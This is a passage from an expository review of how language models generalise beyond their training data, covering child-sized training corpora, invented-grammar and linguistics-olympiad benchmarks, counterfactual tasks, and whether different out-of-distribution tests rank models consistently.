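Filtered corpora are useful for questions about children only if they contain about as much language as a child encounters. Leong and Linzen used 100 million words, which is about the upper limit of Linzen's estimate of what a person encounters in childhood. Their models chose the right sentence in 76.7% of BLiMP's pairs, only slightly worse than the original GPT-2, which was trained on about 80 times as much text. But their training data came from web pages, which are very different from what adults say to a small child.

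In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Aditya Yedetore, Linzen, Robert Frank and Tom McCoy instead trained LSTMs and Transformers on CHILDES transcripts of speech to children. They returned to the question of whether learners move the first auxiliary or the main one when they turn sentences like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into questions. Both kinds of network became good at predicting the speech, but their questions fitted the incorrect first-auxiliary rule better than the correct one. Children learn the correct rule, so they must have something that these networks lacked. It could be an innate bias towards sentence structure, as Chomsky argued, or knowledge of what the sentences mean, which the transcripts don't supply.

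*PoSH-Bench*, a newer set of training corpora and tests, covers question formation and several other constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate knowledge. Transformers trained on 10 to 50 million words of text resembling what children encounter, with the direct evidence removed, generalised to some extent on all the constructions. However, they generalised less well than children and needed more data. Building in three biases proposed by other researchers improved the models' grammar in general but not their results on these constructions.

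In 2023, the BabyLM Challenge turned Linzen's call for small standard corpora into a yearly competition. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organisers test all the models on the same tasks, including BLiMP. Misra and Mahowald used the challenge's 100-million-word corpus for their experiments.

In the first round, many teams presented the text in order of difficulty, as one might with a child, but this mostly didn't help. Changing the network's architecture worked better. The 2024 round had 31 entries, and the winner combined next-word prediction with filling in blanks. The organisers also found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training.

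Limiting the number of words in a corpus doesn't limit how much text a model processes, because the model can go through the same text many times. Dai and colleagues' models predicted new text best after 14 to 17 passes through their corpus. Children don't hear years of conversation repeated in this way. For the 2025 round, the BabyLM organisers limited entrants to ten passes.

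## How can current models be tested when their training data is unknown?

Outsiders can't run filtering experiments on the strongest models of 2026, because their developers don't publish the training data. Testers can instead invent material that didn't exist when training ended, or change the rules of a familiar task so that a remembered answer is wrong.

### Grammars written into the prompt

The most thorough way to make new material is to invent a language. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, put a randomly generated grammar into the prompt, add a string of made-up words, and ask whether the grammar can produce that string. These rules come from one of their small grammars, with the symbols renamed:

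S → A C

A → B A, or A → t23

B → t30, or B → t24

C → t4

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini correctly worked out that S can produce "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4", although the full grammar also contained rules that did not help derive this string. S becomes A C, and C gives the last word, so A has to produce the first four. Using A → B A three times gives B B B A, which can become "t30 t24 t24 t23".

The benchmark has 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 words. Guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight models, scored 70.4%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4% and the larger GPT-4.1 only 53.9%, while three small open models were at chance. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but none did better than guessing on grammars with close to 500 rules.

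The models' written reasoning suggests why. The standard method for this problem takes a number of steps proportional to

number of rules × (length of string)³

so a 50-word string needs 1,000 times as many steps as a 5-word string. A model that followed a valid method would have to write much more for longer strings. But the amount of reasoning peaked early, at around a tenth of what the models were free to use, and then fell. At about the same point, the GPT-4.1 models stopped working through the rules and began to guess from clues such as the length of the string. OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, but its length followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues infer that o3 also started guessing.

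A model has almost certainly never seen the grammar that RELIC puts in its prompt, because there are so many possible grammars. But the type of problem is a standard exercise in computer science, and Petty and colleagues acknowledge that a good score may only show that a model can apply a known method to a new case. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the task requires so many steps. Few people could check a 50-word string against 500 rules by hand, although a laptop running a textbook program could do the roughly 60 million simple steps in seconds. RELIC therefore tests whether a model can complete a long calculation without mistakes at least as much as it tests anything about language. Its scores also date from April and May 2025, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

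*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) makes the task more like using a language. Its grammars describe two invented languages at once, in paired rules. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, and another might translate "rizwevjewkas" in the first as "wekjil" in the second. The model gets the grammar and a sentence in one language and has to produce the exact translation, so it can't succeed by guessing.

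OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and less steeply as the sentences got longer. Word order made almost no difference. GPT-5 did about as well when both languages had English word order as when the second language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in under 1% of the world's languages. A model that merely imitated the languages in its training data should have done worse with the rare order. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were picking the wrong word from the list, leaving a word untranslated or missing one out.

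This is better evidence than earlier tests with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with hardly any written texts. In those tests, models translated with the help of a grammar book, but a later study concluded that they relied mainly on its example sentences rather than its explanations. GPT-5 had no example sentences here, so it must have used the rules.

GPT-5 did best when the second language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse again with Hebrew. With Hebrew letters that carried vowel marks, it got nothing right at any sentence length or grammar size. Petty and colleagues think that models tend to produce sequences of characters like those in their training data. That is plausible, but a score of zero even on three-word sentences could have a simpler cause. Computers can store the same marked Hebrew letter in more than one way, so an exact comparison may mark a correct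 answer wrong.

The invented languages are also much more regular than real ones. Each word has one counterpart, and nothing depends on context. Above all, the prompt states the rules, so the test can't show which rule a model would infer from examples.

### Puzzles from the linguistics olympiad

Linguistics olympiads are competitions for school students. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants have to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Ulwa, for example, "kahma" means "iguana", and "-mana-" means "your" when speaking to several people. The solver has to discover that "-mana-" goes inside the noun, which gives "kahmanama", but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana".

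The languages are real, however, so a model may already know them. To stop models from using that knowledge, *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced letters with other letters throughout each of 82 puzzles from the British olympiad, so that the words became unrecognisable but the reasoning stayed the same.

Random replacement would have spoiled some puzzles. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after the vowels e and i and "-suz" after o and u, with two more forms after the other vowels. A solver can notice that the vowels in each pair sound alike, so the researchers allowed e and i to swap places with another pair but never split a pair. They wrote such restrictions by hand for every puzzle and produced up to six disguised versions of each.

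The leading models scored around 59% on the original puzzles, but the best score on the disguised ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Several checks suggest that knowledge of the languages had raised the original scores. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, the older GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. For instance, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. The drop from original to disguised puzzles was much larger for some well-known languages, averaging 59 points across models for one Japanese and one Finnish puzzle. Scores fell by a similar amount on five puzzles not yet published online, so the models weren't just remembering published answers.

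Odd spelling might also make a puzzle harder for someone who doesn't know the language. Khouja and colleagues tested this with 172 people on six of the easier puzzles, and those who got a respelled version scored 5.7 points lower. Models trained to reason before answering lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles, so on these puzzles they depended no more on the original spelling than people did. This is the only direct comparison with people, and six easy puzzles are too few to be conclusive, but the full 11-point drop clearly overstates how much the models relied on prior knowledge.

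Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts only the worst result among the versions of each question. GPT-5 scored 29% on this measure. The researchers interpret this as a sign of brittle reasoning, but part of the drop would occur even if the spelling had no effect, because a model that makes occasional random mistakes will score lower on the worst of several attempts than on average.

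A few months later, models did far better on new puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were unpublished when the challenge ran. Members of the official jury graded the systems with the same marking schemes they used for the 255 human contestants, including marks for explaining the rules.

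| System | Jury score | Compared with the contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | Gold medal (70.0 or more), fourth place |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | Silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Four mid-size open models, using the best answer to each task | 20.3 | Below an honourable mention (35.3) |
| Best entry limited to one small processor and 30 minutes | 5.9 | Bottom 5% |

Earlier studies consistently found that even the best models did poorly on these puzzles. The strongest commercial models no longer do poorly, although the open models in the table were far behind them.

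To test whether models relied on prior knowledge of the languages, Sánchez and colleagues removed each language's name and background from the puzzles and ran seven models again. On an automatic score out of 100, Claude fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 7.4 points. All of these changes could be due to chance. Only the puzzles in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, became reliably harder. The language's name had been a clue in those puzzles, because "dnye" means "language" and one of the phrases to translate was "English language". With five problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but nothing suggests that prior knowledge explains a gold-medal score.

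The jury noticed that models tended to reason from one question to the next, whereas good contestants found a compact set of rules for the whole problem. This was partly because the researchers had asked the models for a separate explanation with each task. For example, Gemini gave a wrong explanation of the colour words in Yélî Dnye until it was asked directly how they were formed, and then gave the right one. In Komnzo, no model identified "-a-", a short piece of the verb that appears in sentences about the more distant past. But models and people mostly had trouble with the same things. Across all the items in the marking schemes, the correlation between models' and contestants' success rates was 0.57.

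These puzzles are a good test of whether a model can find rules in a small amount of unfamiliar language. The format is familiar, though, because organisers publish past problems with solutions, and contestants practise on them too. Solving the Komnzo problem also differs from learning Komnzo as a child does. The solver deliberately compares sentences, forms hypotheses and checks them, and a reasoning model does something similar in writing. Linzen's main examples, such as verb agreement, concern knowledge that speakers use immediately and often can't explain. A minimal-pair test comes closer to measuring that knowledge because it involves no written reasoning. A gold medal is therefore strong evidence that a model can analyse a new language, but little evidence of what it would learn from the same sentences by word prediction alone.

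### Improbable answers and altered rules

Testers can also keep a familiar task but choose examples whose correct answers are unusual. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict the next word would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

One test asks the model to decode a message in which every letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than moving them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It incorrectly decoded a 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a probable sentence, getting 51% of one set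 of ciphers right, compared with 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words.

We can see how this might happen by treating the model as a reader who is unsure of the decoding:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

For a reader who applies the cipher perfectly, the first term on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how probable the answer is as English. It does matter for an uncertain reader. If the letters favour the right word by 10 to 1, but a wrong word is 100 times more common in that context, the wrong word ends up 10 times more probable. So if the answer's probability as English affects a model's output, that is a sign that the model isn't fully carrying out the procedure.

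OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than earlier models in McCoy, Yao and colleagues' *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as reliably (99.9%) as from the first letter (100%). But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones when the tasks were made harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. It also wrote more reasoning for the rarer 12-place cipher than for the 13-place one, even where it solved both equally well.

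Those results are two years old. The leading models of late 2026 can probably decode such ciphers with few mistakes, so anyone repeating the comparison would need harder items, like those McCoy and colleagues have already used in the sorting task. GPT-5's trouble with marked Hebrew letters may be a more recent example of the same effect.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of a task instead of the probability of its answer. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base nine, where one carries at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and English sentences with reordered words, in which the model had to find the subject and the verb. Unlike in most out-of-distribution tests, the right answer to the same input can change, so a model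 that recalls the usual answer will be wrong.

A model might fail an altered task because it didn't understand the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number follows a given number in base nine. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 did better than chance on most of the altered versions, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. The models therefore had some general ability, along with habits tied to the usual rules. People also have far more practice in base ten, so a gap alone doesn't show that models differ from people.

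In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning did much worse on problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller from 64.2% to 36.0%. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) found average drops of about 41% to 49% when logic questions were disguised, for example by replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The models tested included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

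By contrast, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found only a mild drop. The models read the formal rules of 35 games, with the names in the rules replaced by other terms, and had to work out what would happen several steps later. They evidently did not need to have seen similar game descriptions in training to succeed.

The type of disguise may explain part of the difference. In the game study, random strings of letters did the least harm, and ordinary dictionary words, whose meanings could conflict with the rules, did the most. The planets in the logic questions create a similar conflict. Venus and Mars are the second and fourth planets from the sun, but Jupiter is the fifth and Saturn the sixth, not the sixth and eighth. The disguised question also requires an extra decoding step, which could lower anyone's score. This evidence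 suggests that models handle a new name better than an old name with a new meaning. A test with invented words may therefore miss a weakness that familiar words in unfamiliar roles would reveal.

### Eight examples that fit two rules

Some experiments trained networks from scratch on data that fit two rules, to find out which rule the network would follow. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, ran this kind of test on models that were already trained, using the prompt as a very small training set. The prompt contained up to eight examples of turning a statement into a question, such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becoming "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" In every example, the first auxiliary verb was also the auxiliary of the main clause, so moving either one to the front gave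 the same question.

The model then had to turn "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks" into a question. The main-auxiliary rule produces a question that starts with "Haven't", while the first-auxiliary rule produces one that starts with "Have". For comparison, the model also got new sentences for which both rules produce the same question. A second task used the same design for verb agreement.

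The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families. All but two learned to do the tasks, judging by their high scores on sentences like those in the prompt. Their scores varied widely on the sentences that separate the rules, and model size didn't explain the differences. Models trained on more program code generally did better. For example, CodeLlama beat the larger Llama 2 at forming questions, but it had also had more training overall and extra practice in following instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

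Mueller and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt, which identified the subject and main verb before giving the answer. For questions, this tended to raise accuracy on sentences like those in the prompt but not on others. For verb agreement, reasoning written as program code left accuracy unchanged on sentences like those in the prompt and lowered it on others. A developer who chose between prompts by testing them on familiar examples could therefore pick one that generalises worse.

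These models are from 2023 or earlier, and a leading model of 2026 would probably get few of these questions wrong. The method is still useful because it needs no access to the training data and works with any model that outsiders can prompt.

This test doesn't reproduce the original experiment, because a pretrained model has already read a huge number of English questions, and these support the main-auxiliary rule. If the model gets the zebra sentence right, it may be using what it knows of English rather than choosing between two rules on the basis of eight examples. If it gets the sentence wrong, it may know the grammar but have taken the prompt as an instruction to move the first auxiliary. Testers could prevent the model from relying on its English by writing the ambiguous examples in an invented language, like those in the translation test. The model would then have to choose a rule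 without knowing the language, though it would still have preferences learned from the real languages in its training data.

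## Do different out-of-distribution tests agree?

Studies that compare several out-of-distribution tests mostly find that models rank differently on different tests, although some of the differences come from details of the tests that have little to do with language. If the tests all measured the same ability, a model that beat another on one test would usually beat it on the rest. Researchers assume something like this when they test a model on HANS or COGS alone and draw a general conclusion about how it generalises.

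### Eighteen ways to split four data sets

Sun and colleagues compared tests of compositional generalisation. They used SCAN and COGS, whose sentences come from a program, and GeoQuery and Spider, which contain human-written questions that a model has to turn into database queries. They split each dataset into training and test examples in several ways, for instance by putting the longest examples in the test set or by maximising compound divergence. This gave 18 splits, four of them random. On each split they trained six models: two LSTMs, a Transformer without pretraining, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and a network designed for compositional tasks.

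To measure agreement, they used Kendall's τ, which compares how two tests order each pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average rank correlation between different splits was 0.22, so two tests put a given pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the same split with new random seeds gave 0.76, or about 88%, so randomness in training explains only a small part of the disagreement. Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues used for high agreement, and five of those ten included a random split.

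The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on three of the out-of-distribution tests.

| Model | COGS | SCAN, high compound divergence | Spider, longer examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads in one direction) | 21.3% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 56.1% | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| BART | 78.6% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| T5 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 35.4% |

T5 ranked first on COGS, Spider and SCAN, but BART ranked second on COGS and last on Spider, while the LSTM ranked last on COGS and second on SCAN. On the SCAN test with longer commands, the LSTM beat T5, 15.3% to 14.1%.

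Differences in the kind of generalisation tested, such as coping with longer sentences or with new combinations of words, do not seem to explain the disagreement. Splits of the same kind, applied to different data sets, agreed at only 0.32, slightly less than splits of different kinds applied to the same data set (0.38). The four tests of longer examples agreed at only 0.16 on average, and the SCAN and GeoQuery tests ranked the models in slightly opposite orders (−0.09). Saying that a model "generalises to longer sentences" therefore means little unless the data set is named.

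Splits of the two human-written sets agreed with one another at 0.54, compared with 0.22 for splits of the program-generated ones. This could be a reason to prefer natural data, but there were only two human-written sets and both involve database queries, so their similar tasks may explain the agreement as much as who wrote the questions.

Changing only a test's words also changed its ranking of models. When Sun and colleagues replaced certain words with invented ones, agreement between the new and original versions was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and COGS, and less than 0.3 for SCAN. The altered tests' agreement with the other tests barely rose, from 0.25 to 0.26, so controlling the words does not resolve the disagreement between tests.

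Six models give only 15 pairs to compare, and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.13, so any single value is rough, though the low average is more reliable. Sun and colleagues also checked whether very low or very high scores had produced arbitrary rankings, and found no relation between average accuracy and agreement.

### Seven tests during one fine-tuning run

Boglioni and colleagues asked a related question about natural language inference. They fine-tuned four sizes of Meta's OPT and three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family, on 128 or fewer examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI. They tested each model on the other dataset and on six more. They removed the "neutral" items, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on every dataset. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

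| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | Sentences about photo captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | Several genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Material from science exams | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs that test three shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
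| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Near-identical sentences with reordered words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scored 86% on MultiNLI but only at chance on PAWS. It would appear to generalise much better than the other model if both were tested only on SciTail, but much worse if they were tested only on PAWS.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a model that improves on one of these tests improves on the others. An ordinary correlation would be misleading here, because all the scores tend to rise as the model learns the task. They therefore used a *partial correlation*, which removes the effect of the in-distribution score:

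1. During fine-tuning, save copies of the model at several points, called checkpoints, and test each on every data set.
2. For each out-of-distribution set, fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score on that set from its in-distribution score.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, is positive if the checkpoint did better than its in-distribution score would suggest.
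4. Correlate the residuals for two out-of-distribution sets across the checkpoints.

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints, with the predicted scores in brackets.

| In-distribution score | Test A | Residual, A | Test B | Residual, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 53 (52) | +1 | 58 (60) | −2 |
| 75 | 53 (54) | −1 | 66 (64) | +2 |
| 80 | 55 (56) | −1 | 70 (68) | +2 |
| 85 | 59 (58) | +1 | 70 (72) | −2 |

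The partial correlation between the scores on A and B is −1, because whenever the model did better than expected on A, it did worse than expected on B. The ordinary correlation is 0.67, which on its own would suggest fairly good agreement.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the real data. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MultiNLI made little difference. They conclude that a claim about generalisation needs evidence from several test sets.

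Some of this instability is probably noise. OPT barely beat guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so small changes in its scores on those sets contain little information, and correlations between them could be positive or negative by chance. The table of scores is stronger evidence than the partial correlations, because gaps of 16 to 22 points in opposite directions are too large to be this kind of noise. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and contamination remains possible.

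### The notation of COGS

Two tests of the same ability can also disagree because one is difficult for a reason unrelated to that ability. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) rewrote the formulas used as answers in COGS without changing their meaning.

The network has to produce a position marker such as "x _ 3" as three separate symbols, though only the number carries information. When the researchers deleted the first two symbols, a Transformer's accuracy rose from 74% to 92% on names that it had seen only as subjects and now had to handle as objects. They suggest that the old notation made the network tend to write "x" where a name belonged, because a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times in the training formulas but before "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. This may be why Kim and Linzen's Transformer had more trouble with names than with common nouns.

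The notation also affected the structural cases. To separate depth from length, Wu and colleagues joined training examples into longer ones, which had long formulas and high position numbers but no deeper nesting. Both an LSTM and a Transformer then became much better at sentences with clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

The hardest case was a subject with a modifier, as in "The cake on the table burned". In training, only objects had such modifiers. Objects come late in a sentence, so the modifiers always had high position numbers. The researchers tried several additions to the training data.

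| Added to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent" | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Phrases like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, written in the notation for "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The second and third rows mainly change where modifiers occur, so they are good evidence that position numbers were part of the problem. The last two rows are less convincing, because "a leaf painting the spaceship" also shows the network that a modifier can follow a subject, which is much of what the test was meant to withhold.

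Wu and colleagues question whether this case is a fair test. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently in some respects, so a learner that has seen modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that only objects can have them.

Their revised test, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent numbering as correct. Neither network now fails completely on any case, but the test as a whole is harder than COGS. Scores rose when the researchers restored the position numbers, because numbers that follow word order had made other parts of the task easier. On modified subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%, although the Transformer had done much better on COGS overall.

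Another group had removed the numbers altogether, and models scored much higher, partly because the resulting notation dropped a difficult part of the meaning. It turns "A zebra needs to walk" into something like "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which no longer requires the two zebras to be the same animal.

### How many other verbs SCAN contains

In the training set for SCAN's "jump" test, only three other verbs, "walk", "run" and "look", appear in longer commands. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added more verbs that behave the same way, such as "swim" and "clap". They removed other examples to keep the training set from growing, and "jump" still occurred there only on its own. They left the test unchanged.

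As the number of verbs increased, Transformers' accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect. In one experiment with 100 ordinary verbs and ten that appeared only on their own, the best Transformer got 94.5% of the test commands right. The network's embedding of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which may be why it began to treat "jump" like them.

The number of training words similar to the withheld ones partly explains why the Transformer in Sun and colleagues' study scored 56% on COGS but 0.1% on SCAN's "jump" test. The COGS training set has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names from which the network can learn how the withheld words should behave. When Patel and colleagues removed many of these, accuracy on the withheld words fell.

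The extra verbs helped only if the network saw enough of them in full commands. It failed when 10% of the verbs occurred in 500 commands each, 30% in ten and the rest in one. This matters outside SCAN because ordinary text also has a few very common words and many rare ones.

Patel and colleagues also trained a Transformer on a version of SCAN with 50 verbs and then fine-tuned it on the original. It did very badly on the "jump" test when they let all its weights change, but was almost perfect when they let only the embeddings and the output layer change. A tester could therefore report success or failure for the same pretrained network, depending on how they fine-tuned it.

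SCAN can also be too easy. *Jump to better conclusions* points out that the actions in an answer hardly depend on one another, so overly simple networks can score well without combining words in any interesting way.

### When to stop training

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) dropped Kim and Linzen's rule of ending training when in-distribution performance levels off, and the Transformer's score on the COGS generalisation set rose from 35% to 65%. It reached 81% after they changed a few other settings, such as the learning rate and the scaling of the embeddings. The in-distribution score was close to 100% throughout, so it didn't show that generalisation was still improving. With the original stopping rule, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 gave a score of 2.5%.

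Better settings didn't improve every score much. On CFQ's high-divergence splits, the best networks averaged 20%, up from 19% in earlier work. On COGS, Wu and colleagues report that the improved Transformer got 95% of the lexical cases right and none of the structural ones. The original 35% therefore greatly understated how well a Transformer can use a familiar word in a new role, but Transformers still failed on new structures until Wu and colleagues changed the notation and the training data.

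Deciding when to stop training is awkward because the tester has to base the decision on some score. Keysers and colleagues recommended using a random split, but Csordás and colleagues object that it can't distinguish between models that all score 100% on it. They propose choosing settings with a second out-of-distribution set that is easier than the final test. This would let developers measure progress, but it would also give them some information about how the test differs from the training data, so the final score would no longer show how a model copes with an unexpected change.

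Even with such a set, the choice of metric matters. On CFQ and COGS, a network's loss on the generalisation set sometimes rose while its accuracy was also rising, because the network was becoming more confident in the answers it still got wrong. Stopping training when the loss rose would have produced a less accurate model.

### When the in-distribution score is a good guide

There is also a good deal of evidence that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores rise together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar and new data. On many pairs of data sets, the points fell close to a straight line after a change of scale:

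Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On several of the new test sets, the in-distribution score explained over 99% of the variation between models. Where this holds, a second test shows how far scores drop but hardly changes the ranking of the models. Out-of-distribution tests that all follow such a line will also agree with one another on the ranking.

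Question answering shows a similar pattern. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including questions about news articles, product reviews and film plots. Most models did worse on the other datasets, but among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, SQuAD scores predicted average scores on the other datasets well. Neither architecture nor two training methods designed to make models more robust changed this relationship. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuned language models with different pretraining corpora followed a single line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution scores.

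SQuAD scores were a poor predictor of how fine-tuned models would compare on other test sets with models that only saw the task in a prompt. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other sets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, the models lost part of their advantage over the general trend. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model things that are useful only on SQuAD.

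The linear relationship also doesn't hold for some tasks. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relationship for language-understanding models overall, but an extremely weak one for two paraphrase-recognition tasks. In Miller and colleagues' study, classifiers that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The hundred copies of BERT are another example, since they had nearly equal MultiNLI scores but very different HANS scores.

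In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores can even move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on the same tissue images and, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets. As training continued, the in-distribution score often kept rising while the out-of-distribution score fell. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of which models they compared. When they kept only their own models with the same amount of ordinary training, the downward trend disappeared, and the remaining models had similar in-distribution scores but widely varying scores on the new images.

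In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared ways of changing a model's training data. They found an inverse pattern between the two scores in published results on three NLI benchmarks. In question answering, where the new data differed less from the old, the two scores rose together. They also found that filtering the training data, which had previously helped with out-of-distribution NLI, made out-of-distribution question answering worse.

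A simple calculation shows how all three patterns can arise. Suppose that a shortcut fails on a share p of the in-distribution items and a share q of the out-of-distribution ones. A model has an error rate of s on the items where the shortcut fails and e on all the others. Then

in-distribution error = (1 − p) × e + p × s

out-of-distribution error = (1 − q) × e + q × s

If p and q are similar, as they might be for questions about Wikipedia and questions about news, the two errors are nearly the same mixture and move together. In HANS, q is 50%, while p might be 0.1% in MultiNLI. Reducing s from 100% to zero would then lower the HANS error by 50 points and the MultiNLI error by 0.1 points, so models with the same MultiNLI score can differ widely on HANS. The two errors can also move in opposite directions if a model improves on ordinary items by relying more on the shortcut. If e falls from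 20% to 15% while s rises from 60% to 80%, the MultiNLI error falls by about 5 points and the HANS error rises by 7.5.

Agreement between tests also depends on the range of models compared. Awadalla and colleagues' models had between 11 million and 175 billion weights, and almost any reasonable test will rank most of the strong models above most of the weak ones when the differences are that large. A separate out-of-distribution test is most useful for choosing between models with similar in-distribution scores, particularly if the training data contain a known shortcut. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar limit in image classification. Methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data failed when categories were strongly linked to misleading features, but worked when the researchers examined each category separately.

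For this reason, Teney and colleagues advise against the common practice of selecting the models with the best in-distribution scores and testing only those on new data. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores conflict, this practice discards the models that generalise best before anyone has tested them on new data, and researchers can't detect the conflict from the models that remain.

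## When does a test show that a model generalises as people do?

A model could rank first on every out-of-distribution test without generalising as people do. Most of these tests compare a model's answers with an answer key, and people don't always agree with the key. When researchers test both people and models, they often give them different amounts of practice, ask them different questions and score their answers differently.

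### Three standards

"Generalises as people do" can mean that a model gives the answer experts define as correct. It can mean that the model gives the answers people give, including their mistakes and disagreements. Or it can mean that the model learned to answer from about as much language as a person hears. Linzen's goal in 2020 combined the second and third meanings, but the normative tests he proposed measure the first.

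The sentence "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant hired was stolen" is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb for what the athlete did to the trophy, such as "won". Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) included a slightly longer version in a set of sentences they showed to both people and models in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. People judged sentences of this type correctly only 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, as Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*.

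| Standard | What a model has to do with such sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct | Reject those with a missing verb and accept the complete ones |
| Human-like | Make mistakes about as often as people do, and on the same sentences |
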